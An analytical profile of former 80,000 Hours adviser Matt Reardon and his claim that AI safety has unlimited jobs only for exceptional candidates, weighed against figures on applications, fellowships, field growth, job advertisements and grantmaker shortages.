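# Matt Reardon on jobs, talent and growth in AI safety

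## Who is Matt Reardon, and what experience do his views rest on?

Matt Reardon is an American former lawyer who since 2021 has advised, recruited and trained people who want to do good with their careers, many of them in AI safety. AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. AI policy, or AI governance, is the part concerned with laws, institutions and company rules. Reardon works in field-building, which brings people into a field and trains them through courses, fellowships, student groups and career advice. He thinks AI safety can use almost any number of exceptional people but has little room for others.

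Most of his career has run through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Its members work on global poverty, animal welfare and, increasingly, AI. The movement is small, and in his farewell podcast episode at 80,000 Hours in October 2024, Reardon guessed that between 5,000 and 15,000 people were really engaged in it.

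Reardon spent three years at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit based mainly in London that helps people find careers working on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. It publishes articles and podcasts, lists about 5,000 vacancies a year on a job board, and gives free one-to-one career advice. In a 2024 survey of the EA community, 59% of respondents named it as important in getting them involved (80,000 Hours, 2025). In early 2025, after Reardon had left, it narrowed its main effort to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The people he advised were considering a wider range of causes, so his years there are only partly evidence about AI safety.

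### Career

Reardon earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and economics and a law degree at Harvard, then worked as a patent litigator at the law firm Sidley Austin, according to his LawAI staff profile, *Matt Reardon*. At Harvard he also ran two EA groups, one in the law school and one for all the university's graduate schools. He lists both among his credentials in *12 Theses on EA*, a blog post in which he says he became interested in the movement in 2014 and involved in 2015.

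He joined the one-on-one advising team at 80,000 Hours in 2021. Besides taking calls, he became the team's product manager, responsible for the growth and quality of the service. Some of his work was with groups. *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem* thanks him for leading both career workshops by video at a retreat for EA members in the American Midwest.

In October 2024 Reardon announced that he was leaving for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), which does legal research on AI governance. He stayed there about ten months. In 2026 he founded the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST) with Sarah Bluhm, who had worked on university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism. NEST trains and funds the people who run EA groups, and emphasizes discussing ideas rather than filling jobs. When he announced NEST, he introduced himself as a former lawyer and 80,000 Hours adviser who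 "blogs, tweets, and podcasts about EA".

### What an adviser sees

On an advising call, a person talks through career plans and doubts, and the adviser suggests next steps or makes introductions. In the 80,000 Hours episode, Reardon said he tried to make people more alert to whether they were in the right place, or which place they should aim for, because he thinks jobs are "sticky". An employer hires the best candidate it can find, the person does reasonably well, the two sides get to know each other, and nobody asks again whether someone else would do the job better or whether this person belongs somewhere else. He expects non-profits to suffer more from this than companies do, because they have no profit figure to judge by.

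An adviser at 80,000 Hours also sees a long queue. These are the organisation's figures for the years closest to Reardon's time there, with the ratio worked out from them:

| Year | Applications for advice | Calls held | Applications per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 7.2 |

The ratio is rough, since one person may have several calls. Still, applications more than quadrupled while calls rose by a little over half, and 80,000 Hours raised its bar for accepting people. The team held 4,247 calls from 2022 to 2024. If Reardon held even a tenth of them, he had more than 400 conversations about people's career plans.

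The sample is unusual, though, because advisers mostly talk to people who have already passed a screen. 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* asks for an interest in its chosen problems and the ability to excel in a challenging career. An AI system now helps with the first round of screening, using criteria that staff developed from more than 20,000 hand-reviewed applications and 6,000 calls. The team knows the people who failed the screen mainly from their application forms.

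Over the two and a half years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and sponsored YouTube videos. It cut back after an internal analysis in 2025 found that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. Anyone working there in 2023 or 2024 would have seen demand for advice climb steeply, but some of that growth came from advertising, so the table is not a measure of how many able people want to work on AI safety.

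An adviser learns less about employers than about job seekers. 80,000 Hours deals with employers mostly through other teams. Its headhunting service, which draws up lists of candidates for hiring managers, ran 129 searches in 2024 and sent out 3,960 names, about 31 per search. 80,000 Hours also surveys employers. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reported that, among 45 organisations with usable answers, about 21% of top candidates had come through the job board, while the number of weaker candidates from there had gone up. An adviser can learn from colleagues which applicants got jobs, but it is much harder to find out how well they did those jobs a year later, which one would most want to know before saying who is good enough.

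Reardon's first full year as an adviser, 2022, was a boom year for EA funding. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was putting large sums into EA projects until it collapsed that November, and people with a plausible plan could expect funding. In the 2026 Forum post announcing the project that became NEST, Reardon regretted how slow he had been to see the opportunity and wrote that as a new adviser he "allowed people a lot of excuses". His later advice may be severe partly because he is correcting for what he regards as his own early softness.

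### What a programme head sees

At LawAI, Reardon would shift from asking what a particular person should do to asking whom a particular organisation could use. He described the job in the same farewell episode, before he had started it, so his account is only a plan. He expected to be a sort of in-house 80,000 Hours. He would survey the available legal talent, work out whom LawAI wanted to reach and what it wanted them to know, and organise talks and conferences for them.

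The other half of the job was recruitment. LawAI takes on research fellows for a winter, a summer or a year. Fellowships in this field are paid, fixed-term programmes that train newcomers, often under a mentor, before they seek permanent work. Reardon had to find candidates and prepare them to be productive from the start. Nearly all were lawyers and law students, with perhaps a few academics from related subjects. He hoped that some would go on to full-time posts. LawAI's later staff profile matches this account, listing him as in charge of research fellowships, recruiting and outreach to other organisations.

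His explanation of what the fellows were for shows how specific the required skill is. Policy researchers might propose an "if-then" rule under which a developer faces certain consequences if its AI model has some dangerous capability. That may be fine as a statement of what society should want. A lawyer then works out how a reader who dislikes the goal, or what the words might imply, would interpret each phrase, and which existing laws would help that reader challenge it. The lawyer rewrites the text until it produces the intended result even when that reader interprets it.

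Reardon also discussed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models that the governor had just vetoed. He thought the bill mostly clarified existing law, under which whoever causes harm should compensate the victim. Opponents had used this point to argue that a new statute was unnecessary. But if a developer releases a model openly, someone else modifies it, and it changes hands several times before a user does something terrible with it, a court might decide that the chain is too long for the original developer to count as a cause of the harm. Reardon worried that company lawyers could now strengthen that argument by citing the bill's failure as a sign that the state wanted only close causal links to count. He did not think this would weigh very heavily with a court, and he admitted that he had been out of legal practice for more than three years. Still, his worry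 is a fair example of the skill he was going to recruit for, which many intelligent people who care about AI risk would need years of training to acquire.

Running a fellowship also lets a recruiter watch a person work for months, which an adviser doesn't get to do. Reardon had reason to value that. He said in the 80,000 Hours episode that hiring rounds are "not super predictive" however carefully an employer designs them, and used himself as the example. LawAI had ranked him first, but he still wondered whether he had given it enough information to choose him, since he was not entirely clear what he would be doing.

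### Where his views appear

Reardon's position has to be pieced together from posts, comments and talk, because he has not set it out in a book or a long paper. He writes as Mjreard on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, often in short replies to other people's posts. He publishes longer essays in his Substack newsletter, From Matter, and copies some of them to the Forum. While at 80,000 Hours he ran an informal series of conversations on its second podcast feed, 80k After Hours, and he has since started another podcast. He also gives career talks at EA conferences.

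Reardon posts on X as "mjreard", where he mostly argues with critics of effective altruism (EA). In 2024, the Forum user JWS gave him a mock award for pushing back on some of the worst attacks on EA on X, in a thread of such awards that began in 2023 (JWS, 2023).

Reardon wrote *12 Theses on EA* during a stretch of daily blogging. He presented its twelve paragraphs, including the one with his statement about exceptional candidates, as ideas he might expand, and asked readers to tell him which seemed interesting or wrong. His podcast remarks are even looser. It is therefore more reasonable to hold him to his general position than to his exact wording.

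### Likely biases

His most obvious stake is in community-building. NEST supports EA groups and presents itself as an alternative to groups that recruit for particular organisations or fields. If most of the people those groups recruit will never get the jobs, NEST's approach looks better. Reardon acknowledges part of this stake in *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, his 2026 essay on why he founded NEST. He says community work is more neglected than direct work on big problems, and adds that he is "biased by the fact that this is what excites me personally".

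The order of events counts somewhat in his favour, because his opinion seems to have led to the organisation. In *12 Theses on EA*, he already criticised job-centred recruitment and argued for building communities for their own sake, and the credentials he listed there ended with his ten months in an AI organisation. When he was an adviser, his interest lay the other way, because a careers service has every reason to tell people that good jobs await them.

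Reardon's views also reflect his temperament. In the farewell episode for 80,000 Hours, he described himself at work as a curmudgeon for whom "nothing is ever good enough" and said he actively disliked the office habit of exchanging compliments. He attributed this mostly to his surroundings and thought it was probably a rather bad reaction to them. He had been much humbler at the law firm, where he worked among partners with decades of practice and better grades than his. Readers should probably allow for this when he criticises 80,000 Hours. He has also questioned in print its narrowing to AGI, and would prefer it to assess a range of causes and let its readers choose.

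Reardon's time at Harvard Law School and a large commercial firm may also have shaped his views, though this is conjecture. Both are highly selective and choose people early in their careers, so someone who has been through them could easily come to see steep selection as normal in a serious profession.

Reardon's most important gap in experience for AI safety is in technical research. He has recruited lawyers at one institute for about ten months. He has talked with many people who hoped to become technical researchers, but none of the posts he lists involved supervising such researchers or choosing between them for a laboratory job. He has had to find legal and policy talent himself, but he knows engineers and scientists as an adviser, and most of what he knows about the standard they must meet will have come from the people who hire them.

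## Is AI safety short of jobs or of exceptional candidates?

Reardon thinks AI safety is short of exceptional candidates. The eleventh of his *12 Theses on EA*, posted to the EA Forum on 6 November 2025, begins "Field builders need to get comfortable with elitism". The thesis is about EA jobs in general, but these include AI safety jobs, because the recruiters he names are 80,000 Hours, research fellowships and university groups, and 80,000 Hours had by then turned mainly to AI.

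Reardon writes that the usual opening pitch for EA is "we have the jobs", or at least that newcomers hear it that way. They then find 300 applicants for each role, and some of those who fail complain on the Forum. His explanation is that there are "an unlimited number of jobs, but only for exceptional candidates", and he wants recruiters to say this early. Recruiters needn't tell a newcomer that he or she isn't good enough, because they don't know the person well enough to predict that, and Reardon expects people to understand this. Recruiters can still make the problems sound interesting enough to explore despite the poor odds.

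Reardon gives no source for the ratio and doesn't say which openings he means or define "exceptional". "Unlimited" can't be literally true, since every employer has a budget. The most sensible reading is probably that an employer who meets someone good enough will find the money and the work for them, even without an advertised vacancy. Each additional exceptional candidate would then add a job instead of competing for a fixed number of places.

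### What 300 applicants per role means

The ratio sounds like 300 people for every job, but the same people apply again and again. Suppose 100 roles are open and each attracts 300 applications, which makes 30,000. If each person applies to 20 roles, only 1,500 people sent those applications, or 15 per role. To get the number of people per role, divide the applications per role by the applications per person:

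| Applications per person | People per role | Share who get a role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 60 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 15 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 6 | 16.7% |

The last column assumes that employers fill every role and nobody takes two. If each person sends 20 applications, the ratio overstates the scarcity of places by a factor of 20, but 14 out of 15 people still don't get one. Twenty is only a guess at how many applications a determined job seeker might send.

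The 300:1 ratio also doesn't give any particular person's chances, because employers don't choose at random. If each application had a 1 in 300 chance, someone would need to send about 208 for an even chance of at least one offer. But a strong applicant might get three offers from 20 applications, while a weak one could send 208 and get none.

A bigger problem with using the ratio as evidence is that it can be the same whether the field is short of jobs or of candidates. If 400 of the 1,500 people could do the work well, 100 of them get jobs, 300 miss out, and the field is short of jobs. If only 60 could do it well, employers leave 40 roles empty or fill them with people they have doubts about, and the field is short of candidates. Employers receive 30,000 applications, 300 per role, in both cases. To find out which case is closer to the truth, one has to know whether employers struggle to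 fill their roles and whom they turn away.

There are examples of both shortages. In May 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving extended its deadline for hiring AI safety grantmakers because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. In a comment on the post, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled asking why charities didn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. He was told that grantmakers had to be relatively senior, perhaps with six or more years of work experience, and focused on AI safety.

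The example on the other side is a comment on *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler*, published that same month by Jen Baik, an EA organiser in San Francisco. The post urged laid-off tech workers to consider AI safety. The commenter, from a safety organisation, wrote that getting a job in the field had historically taken either exceptional talent or exceptional passion and persistence, but that the organisation's latest hiring round drew so many qualified candidates that it turned down good people who had both.

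If that commenter uses "exceptional" the way Reardon does, he is wrong about those people. He could reply that they were only very good, but he would then need a standard for "exceptional" that someone could apply before the hiring round. If the word just means whoever gets hired, his claim is true by definition and useless to anyone planning a career.

### Money without managers

People debated the same puzzle on the Forum in February 2026, though none of them were responding to Reardon. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why people with elite credentials struggled to find work on problems that 80,000 Hours called neglected. Nick also asked why the organisations, many of which had money, weren't creating more jobs if the next five to ten years were so important. If only a few people would get elite roles and the rest would help from outside, Nick wanted recruiters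 to say so plainly.

Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied the same day with two explanations. Applicants often have great credentials but lack the skills a role needs, or enough background in EA or AI safety. And an organisation may want more people working on its problem but lack the managers to take them on. Barnes added that competition was especially stiff at EA organisations, and that there were many useful jobs elsewhere.

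Nick wasn't satisfied, arguing that an employer with 300 good applicants will take whoever can deliver soonest with the least supervision, and can call everyone else a poor fit. When technology companies urgently needed staff during the pandemic, they hired people who were not quite right and trained them. If management limits hiring, Nick argued, funders should pay for middle managers and training. I think this is the better of the two arguments on urgency, although another commenter, Ula Zarosa, pointed out that a charity which hires faster than it can use people well may spend more than it adds in impact.

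Barnes's point about managers weakens Reardon's claim. A brilliant graduate who needs close supervision takes up as much of a manager's time as an ordinary one, so there can't be unlimited jobs for brilliant graduates while managers are scarce. Reardon's claim is more believable for people who add some management capacity, such as founders, experienced managers and researchers able to lead a team. A short 2026 post on the EA Forum's *AI safety* page described much the same people. It listed founders, grantmakers and research leads first among the shortages, and its writer thought employers wanted ambitious people who would try to manage themselves.

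Even experienced managers may have trouble getting hired. Alex Parry, another commenter in the February thread, thought EA employers gave too much weight to experience inside the movement, so that candidates with a couple of years in EA-type jobs could beat people who had held much more responsible positions elsewhere. Parry was relying on conversations with mid-career job seekers, who have an obvious reason to see it that way, and noticed that readers were voting the comment down. Still, if Parry is even partly right, employers are causing some of the shortage of experienced managers themselves.

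### Who counts as exceptional?

Reardon didn't define "exceptional" in his eleventh thesis, and one commenter on *12 Theses on EA* argued that people don't agree on what it means or how to measure it, and that their ideas about it often predict performance badly. Reardon partly concedes this when he says that recruiters can't tell who is inordinately talented. He has also called hiring rounds poor predictors. But if neither recruiters nor employers can reliably recognise exceptional people, some of those people will be rejected, and the unlimited jobs he describes won't help them.

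The same commenter thought employers were extremely averse to risk, for understandable reasons. An employer with one post asks who can fill it most safely, not how to make the best use of each applicant. Good results in a work test often aren't enough to get someone hired, so a talented newcomer may never get the chance to show what they can do. In a discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a commenter who had worked in financial and professional services said that firms there largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving a post unfilled. Small charities can't easily do the same, because one bad hire does far more damage in a team of eight than in a bank.

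Talented people can also arrive at the wrong time. The right organisation may not exist yet, or funders may be slow to see the need for it. Research fashions also change. The critic of the thesis cited AI safety's move from interpretability, the study of how models work internally, to evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. Someone who was a poor fit for the first might have been an excellent fit for the second, and "exceptional" would then describe a match between a person and a job at a particular moment. The grantmaking posts fit this description too, since even a very able 22-year-old won't have six years of experience.

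A second critic objected to treating talent as something people either have or lack. This commenter works in a part of cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together, and preferred a good coach's message that becoming a great player is very hard, but someone who keeps turning up and working at it might make it. The commenter said that even among people who understand related subjects, only one in 10 or 20 really takes to the work. Because the commenter can't tell in advance which one it will be, their answer is to give time to anybody who wants to try.

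I don't think Reardon and the second critic disagree much about the odds. Reardon never says that ability is fixed, though a phrase like "inordinately talented people" can suggest it, and he too wants people to explore the work before anyone judges them. They differ on who should put in the time to find out who can do the work. The second critic wants experienced people to spend their hours on newcomers. Experienced people have few hours to spare, so this works better for a small specialty than for a field with thousands of hopefuls.

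### What recruiters should tell people

Reardon says recruiters avoid frankness because it can seem harsh and because they are afraid of putting off someone who would have succeeded. They have this fear because they are "being scored on how many people land jobs", while nobody counts the people who feel they have wasted their time. For example, a recruiter might encourage 15 people, one of whom eventually gets a job, and report one placement. If the recruiter is frank instead and eight of them give up, including the one who would have been hired, the recruiter has no placement to report, and the months the other seven saved don't appear in any report.

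He doesn't cite any organisation's targets as evidence. He probably knew from his time at 80,000 Hours how at least one organisation measured itself, but readers have to take his word for it.

In a later comment, Reardon defended behaviour much like what he had criticised. He was responding to *Critique*, in which a 19-year-old who claimed no expertise complained that the Forum neglected practical questions. For example, *Critique* objected that people recommend jobs at leading AI companies or in AI governance without saying how likely applicants are to get one. It suggested that an average person might do better to become a doctor and donate part of the salary, which the movement calls earning to give.

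Replying as Mjreard, Reardon said that an exceptionally talented person who follows advice meant for the average person loses vastly more than an average person who follows advice meant for the exceptional. He added that people are bad at judging themselves, whether they overrate or underrate their talent, and that advice gets through less well the more caveats it has. He therefore called aiming advice at the exceptional "the bet to make", even if many others will try and fail.

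The bet depends on numbers Reardon doesn't give. If one listener in 100 is exceptional, bold advice does more good than harm only if the benefit of keeping that person is more than 99 times the harm to each of the others. That could easily be true if the others each lose a weekend to reading, but it is much less obvious if they lose two years to applications and half-abandon their careers.

Another commenter replied that very talented people should be able to ignore advice that doesn't suit them, and that EA had harmed people who needed something more grounded. Mjreard partly agreed, but worried that a smart person who hears inapplicable advice may stop listening to whoever gave it, so an adviser has only a few chances and shouldn't use them for "lower-value content".

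He can hold both views up to a point. A recruiter can be candid without piling on caveats by saying in two sentences that most people who try will fail and that nobody yet knows who will succeed, then spending the rest of the hour on the problem itself. But if people are as bad at judging themselves as he says, some exceptional but underconfident people will hear "only for exceptional candidates" and leave, which is the mistake he thinks recruiters are too afraid of making. In the thesis, he attributes recruiters' upbeat advice to a bad incentive, but in the comment he explains the same advice as a reasonable bet. Both explanations may be true, but the second makes the recruiters look much less blameworthy.

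The wording therefore matters. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* describes a temptation to tell applicants who weren't confident of their fit to "save yourself the trouble". That would screen people by confidence, which Reardon distrusts. He instead gives the odds and lets listeners decide. In the February argument, Zarosa doubted that there was any good way to explain the competition without losing some of the great people charities need.

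Anaeli V., also in that thread, thought that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably better or worse than the best of the full pool. By a rough calculation, at least an employer with perfect judgement would notice a difference. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 300 people will on average be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a random 30 about 2.0. If the hiring process correlates at 0.5 with later performance, the loss falls from over 0.8 of a standard deviation to about 0.4. It would be smaller still if frankness mainly put off weaker applicants, and larger if it put off modest ones, but nobody in these threads offers data on which of them leave.

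Overselling can also put people off. Ebenezer Dukakis compared EA's recruiters with a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The other customers won't come back, even though the tacos might be as good as promised. The comparison seemed apt to one reader who wanted to change careers but had small children and no degree from a top college. This reader wanted to know if organisations could fill every post with recent elite graduates.

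Baik made the complaint most forcefully, around August 2026, though she wasn't addressing Reardon either. Writing as jenba in *jenba's quick takes*, she criticised the AI safety field for advertising a "desperate" talent bottleneck, which she called "deeply misleading". She wrote that Google doesn't tell applicants it is desperate for staff, and Harvard doesn't say it is desperate for students. AI safety organisations had rejected her many times, and she had coached more than 70 people who were trying to change careers, many of them dejected. She suggested that employers say instead that roles are competitive and that they would still love to see an application.

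Three months earlier she had been recruiting people herself. In her May appeal she told people with five to ten years in technology that they were qualified for much of what the field needed, though she warned that the search would be hard. In *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* she describes telling people that research was competitive "but everything else is desperately needed". The appeal brought 27 requests for calls. By July she reported course applications, introductions, a place on a residency and one candidate in late-stage interviews, but no completed hire, though a month or two is too short to expect many. No one has mentioned her having a placement target, which suggests that a recruiter can oversell the jobs out of enthusiasm, without the incentive Reardon blames.

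## How fast is the field growing, and what holds back hiring?

AI safety organisations have probably grown by 25% to 40% a year since 2022, but they still hire far fewer people than complete the field's training programmes. Reardon's recent comments on the EA Forum don't estimate this growth, so these figures come from other people.

In 2026 Reardon wrote instead about money and the size of the EA movement. In the post announcing what became NEST, he expected a wave of new projects, helped by Anthropic, an AI company whose founders have committed to giving away most of their wealth. He complained that EA "in all its forms is still so small" and doubted that it would find its next leaders by offering "cushy, well-scoped research roles at buttoned-up think tanks".

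By the middle of the year, Reardon was describing a shortage of people in his own line of work. In *Building Ideas-First EA*, he thought it easily worth paying a full-time organiser at each university on NEST's list, if he could find people with "the context, judgment, extraversion, motivation, and work ethic". He was writing about student groups rather than AI safety jobs, but his eleventh thesis describes the same pattern, in which money is available and the right people are missing. The first quality he lists is context, though, which people get by spending time in a field.

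### How many people work in AI safety?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025, counting part-timers as fractions. He found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, he guessed the share.

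| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two counts | Yearly growth McAleese reports for 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | – |

Summaries usually quote the last column. *Field Building Analysis*, for example, gives growth of 21–30% "since 2020", but McAleese got those rates by fitting curves to data that start in 2010. The field grew slowly until about 2020, so one curve through all fifteen years shows slower growth than the last three years had. The 30% is also only approximate, because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical numbers. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls each year.

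His method probably lowers the fitted rates further. The tables list one headcount for each organisation, and he seems to have used that number for every year since its founding, which would give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The same method gives a total of 386 people at the technical organisations active in 2022, although his estimate at the time was 300.

The 71% for non-technical work is probably too high. The non-technical organisations on McAleese's 2025 list that already existed in 2022 now have 294 staff, nearly three times the 100 people he counted that year. Some of them have grown, but he may also have counted more broadly in 2025. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where McAleese counted 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Still, some of the growth is real. McAleese found 45 researchers using the "AI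 governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025.

Other errors make the total too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work under another name. The researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and estimated the centre's technical staff at about 18, while McAleese's figure was 10. McAleese accepted the point about academics. The rate of growth may be more reliable than the total if he missed a similar share of people both times.

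A good count of the field's workers in 2026 is hard to find. Weronika Żurek searched for everything published on hiring in the field for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), and ended by asking for someone to produce such a count. If McAleese's fitted growth rates held for another year, the field had about 1,375 workers in September 2026. If it grew by 40% instead, it had about 1,540.

### Fellows and places

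Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for the entire field in 2025. She discusses them under technical research. If nearly all of them are technical, it is fairer to compare them with his figure of 600 technical workers, whom they would outnumber by three or four to one.

Depending on which growth rate is used, the field adds roughly 275 to 440 posts a year, or one for every five to nine fellows who finish. This ratio somewhat overstates the competition, because employers also replace people who leave, some fellows go to universities or companies outside McAleese's list, and some do two fellowships.

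According to Żurek, MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work on AI safety. If 80% of the 2026 fellows across all programmes did so, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, more than it employed in 2025. Żurek doubts that most programmes do as well as MATS, especially the short or remote ones. Judging by these figures, she seems to be right, unless the field is much bigger than McAleese found or is about to grow much faster.

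These fellows have already been through a selective process, since many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Żurek reports that many also leave places unfilled. This is good evidence for Reardon's view, because a programme with spare money and desks rejects applicants because it doesn't think they are good enough.

Żurek, by contrast, thinks programmes lose many promising people more or less by chance, because even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with later performance, and staff facing thousands of applications can give each one very little time. One of her remedies, which would take little effort, is to tell rejected applicants who met the standard that they did, and send them straight to the interview stage of a similar programme.

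### Technical research

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. They came from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. The interviews were mostly about technical work. He found plenty of talented junior researchers and a shortage of senior people to supervise them.

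A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, however much money the organisation has. This limits absorptive capacity, the number of new people that organisations can manage, train and use well in a given period. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of McAleese's 1,100 workers can supervise and that each can take on two newcomers a year. The field could then absorb 440 newcomers a year. Each additional supervisor would raise that limit by two, but more junior applicants would not change it.

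Employers respond by hiring people who need little supervision. They can't risk mistakes, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong reference from a colleague they trust. This favours people who already know someone in the field, and a good insider may be hired over an exceptional outsider.

Some of what employers want does sound like talent. Teichman says "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance, is perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Some interviewees said a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. These points support Reardon's view that exceptional people are scarce and his doubt that anyone can recognise them quickly.

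Other jobs depend more clearly on experience. Safety engineers at the leading AI companies must add new safeguards to a working product without making the product worse at coding or following instructions. They usually need years in the software industry, and the companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. AI tools are widening the gap between experienced and junior engineers, because juniors often accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

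Research managers are a harder case for Reardon. Żurek lists them among the hardest senior people to find, and adds that a great research manager needn't be a great researcher. So a capable person who would never do outstanding research could ease one of the field's worst shortages. Reardon could call that person an exceptional manager, but in a field full of research fellowships, a newcomer will probably take "exceptional" to mean exceptional at research.

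Interviews like these give impressions rather than measurements, and MATS chose whom to approach. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since it trains junior researchers and asks for donations at the end of its report. But it gains little by announcing that employers can't absorb those researchers, so its main finding is fairly credible. More seriously, much of the evidence comes from the same few people. Ryan Kidd of MATS guided Teichman's study, gave McAleese data and commented on Żurek's draft, and Żurek warns that her review leans heavily on what Kidd and MATS have published.

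### Policy work

Much less is known about policy hiring. Teichman held fewer interviews on it, and Żurek found almost no current public information about what policy organisations need. The most thorough public account she found dates from 2023. Some newer unpublished data suggested that these organisations need people who combine technical and policy knowledge, as well as experienced political operators.

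Teichman's interviewees also wanted experience. They said many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make rules. People learn much of this only by working in government. The candidates who succeed can also build relationships with opponents and accept partial wins, which some very good analysts can't do.

Żurek counts about 15 to 20 policy fellowships and guesses that they produce several hundred fellows a year. At least a few accepted fewer people than they could have, despite plenty of applications, so the bar seems high in policy too. But policy jobs also have requirements that talent alone can't meet. Some government posts are open only to citizens or people with a security clearance, others require a law or policy degree, and much of the work is in Washington or Brussels. The claim that exceptional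 candidates have unlimited jobs is therefore weakest for people these requirements exclude, such as a brilliant Indian graduate who can't take a job reserved for American citizens.

### What employers advertise

Job advertisements are less open to interpretation than interviews. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 open jobs listed in eight AI safety organisations' hiring systems on 17 June 2026. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, meaning the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% (about 32) had explicitly senior titles such as director or chief of staff.

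Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so the true share open to beginners could be much higher. The sample is also small, covering only eight organisations with public job feeds. It leaves out jobs that employers fill through their contacts, and many of those jobs are senior.

Counting vacancies on a single day also overrepresents jobs that take longer to fill, because they are more likely to be open that day. If senior posts stay open for six months and junior posts for six weeks, an employer that hires equal numbers of each will usually have about four senior vacancies for every junior one. The snapshot is therefore better evidence that senior jobs are hard to fill than that organisations rarely hire juniors.

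Only 11 of the 69 advertisements listed a minimum level of experience, and the median minimum was four years. Millions of people have worked that long, so meeting the requirement is little evidence of exceptional talent.

### Money and grantmakers

Money is not the main limit for the field as a whole. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from its main partner, Good Ventures, to AI work in 2026, according to its May recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Dozens of other philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions over the next several years.

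Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If they gave out $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17–33 million on average. They also look for founders and help design projects, so they can't simply approve applications faster.

A particular organisation can still be short of money. Żurek thinks well over half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund whole categories of work. A good project in one of those categories may have few other places to apply.

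Funders disagree about how much experience a grantmaker needs. Scott Alexander had heard that grantmakers had to be fairly senior. But Hazell wrote that his job at Coefficient Giving was his first proper full-time AI safety job after graduate school, and Jake Mendel, who works there, has written that even junior grantmakers can help develop its technical strategy. Another grantmaker told Żurek that it is usually better to hire a young person who shares the organisation's aims and let them learn, because experienced outsiders don't always work out. Żurek points out that this grantmaker had also started young. If these grantmakers are right, judgement and motivation matter more than years of work, which is closer to Reardon's view than most of the evidence on hiring is.

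### Managers and suitable applicants

80,000 Hours' career review on scaling AI safety organisations cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. In both, employers had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager. The surveys rank how hard posts are to fill, so there may be few openings even for the posts near the top. But a few unfilled posts of this kind can delay a lot of other hiring. Żurek suggests that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. 80,000 Hours knows of a non-profit that wants to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year.

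Many of these jobs attract plenty of applicants. Żurek heard that openings for generalists often draw hundreds, almost none of whom suit the employer. For senior operations posts, employers typically have to choose between juniors who share their aims and experienced people who don't. 80,000 Hours says that employers want management experience together with knowledge of AI safety, commitment to it and good strategic judgement. This combination can be much rarer than any one of these qualities. For example, if one experienced manager in ten knows the field well, and one in ten of those has good judgement, only one in 100 has both.

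An experienced manager can learn about AI safety much faster than a 22-year-old can gain ten years of management experience. Even so, many organisations prefer to train and promote their own junior staff. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would give up several years of management experience to get someone who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategic questions. This is some of the best evidence for Reardon's view, because that employer is choosing judgement over experience. Another expert found good programme managers harder to hire than researchers simply because fewer people want the job.

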